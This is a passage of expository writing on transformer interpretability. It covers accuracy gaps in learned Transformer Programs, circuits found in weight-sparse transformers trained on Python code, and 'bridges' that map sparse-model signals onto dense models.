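In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the approach more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if every token was right.

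| | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct | Complete answers after changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% |

(The changes included different examples, more data and larger models. For ranking, the test set changed as well.)

A perfect test score can be misleading. One program had to report how often each value occurs in a list, and it got every sampled test list right. But when given seven 4s, it answered six. Its code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no output label for seven, because that answer never appeared in the training data.

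Lee and colleagues then ran another model for this task on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. It was wrong on 42 of them. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. Reading the program led the researchers to add examples with larger counts, and the five models they then retrained were right on every input.

The ranking program was much less readable, with more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should have returned 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to the last step, which adds up weighted evidence for each possible answer. The program had counted the 4s correctly, but this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual errors like this one but could not describe the whole ranking algorithm.

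They also found that much accuracy is lost as mixtures turn into single choices. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% of the answers' digit sequences right. Unlike Blasig's weight penalty, the temperature changes on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model has adapted.

### Transformers with few connections

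Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a less drastic change. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily contribute to many features.

To measure readability, the researchers used 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping error below a set level, fixing each removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

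One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, an early layer produces one signal indicating a quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

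Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a fixed threshold. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the average and cause an error, and it did, even in the complete model. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered for nested brackets also uses averages, but it compares them with the start marker's share of the tokens, which also shrinks as the input grows.

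These predictions are stronger evidence than a high fidelity score on familiar inputs, because the researchers derived them from the circuit before testing them. But they concern one task, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple. Each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, some nodes still served several purposes.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. The old assumption that each part of a network has a meaning can therefore hold at least partly for a transformer, if training enforces it.

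Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

### Explaining the model in use

Craven objected to special training because the explanation then describes a different network from the one people use. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by working with normally trained transformers, though only small ones. A Transformer Program also avoids the problem if it is accurate enough for people to use the program itself.

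Gao and colleagues have a third answer, which they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and feedforward layer. During training, they also run mixtures with some layers from each model and require these to make nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

A researcher can then find a meaningful signal in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the dense model was completing a string that began with a double quotation mark. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of mark made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, changing a signal to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while" made the dense model more likely to end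 the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

The two tests show that some signals in the sparse model have counterparts in the dense one, but not that the dense model combines them in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Because explaining an entire frontier model this way would take too much computation, they suggest training bridged sparse models only on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.
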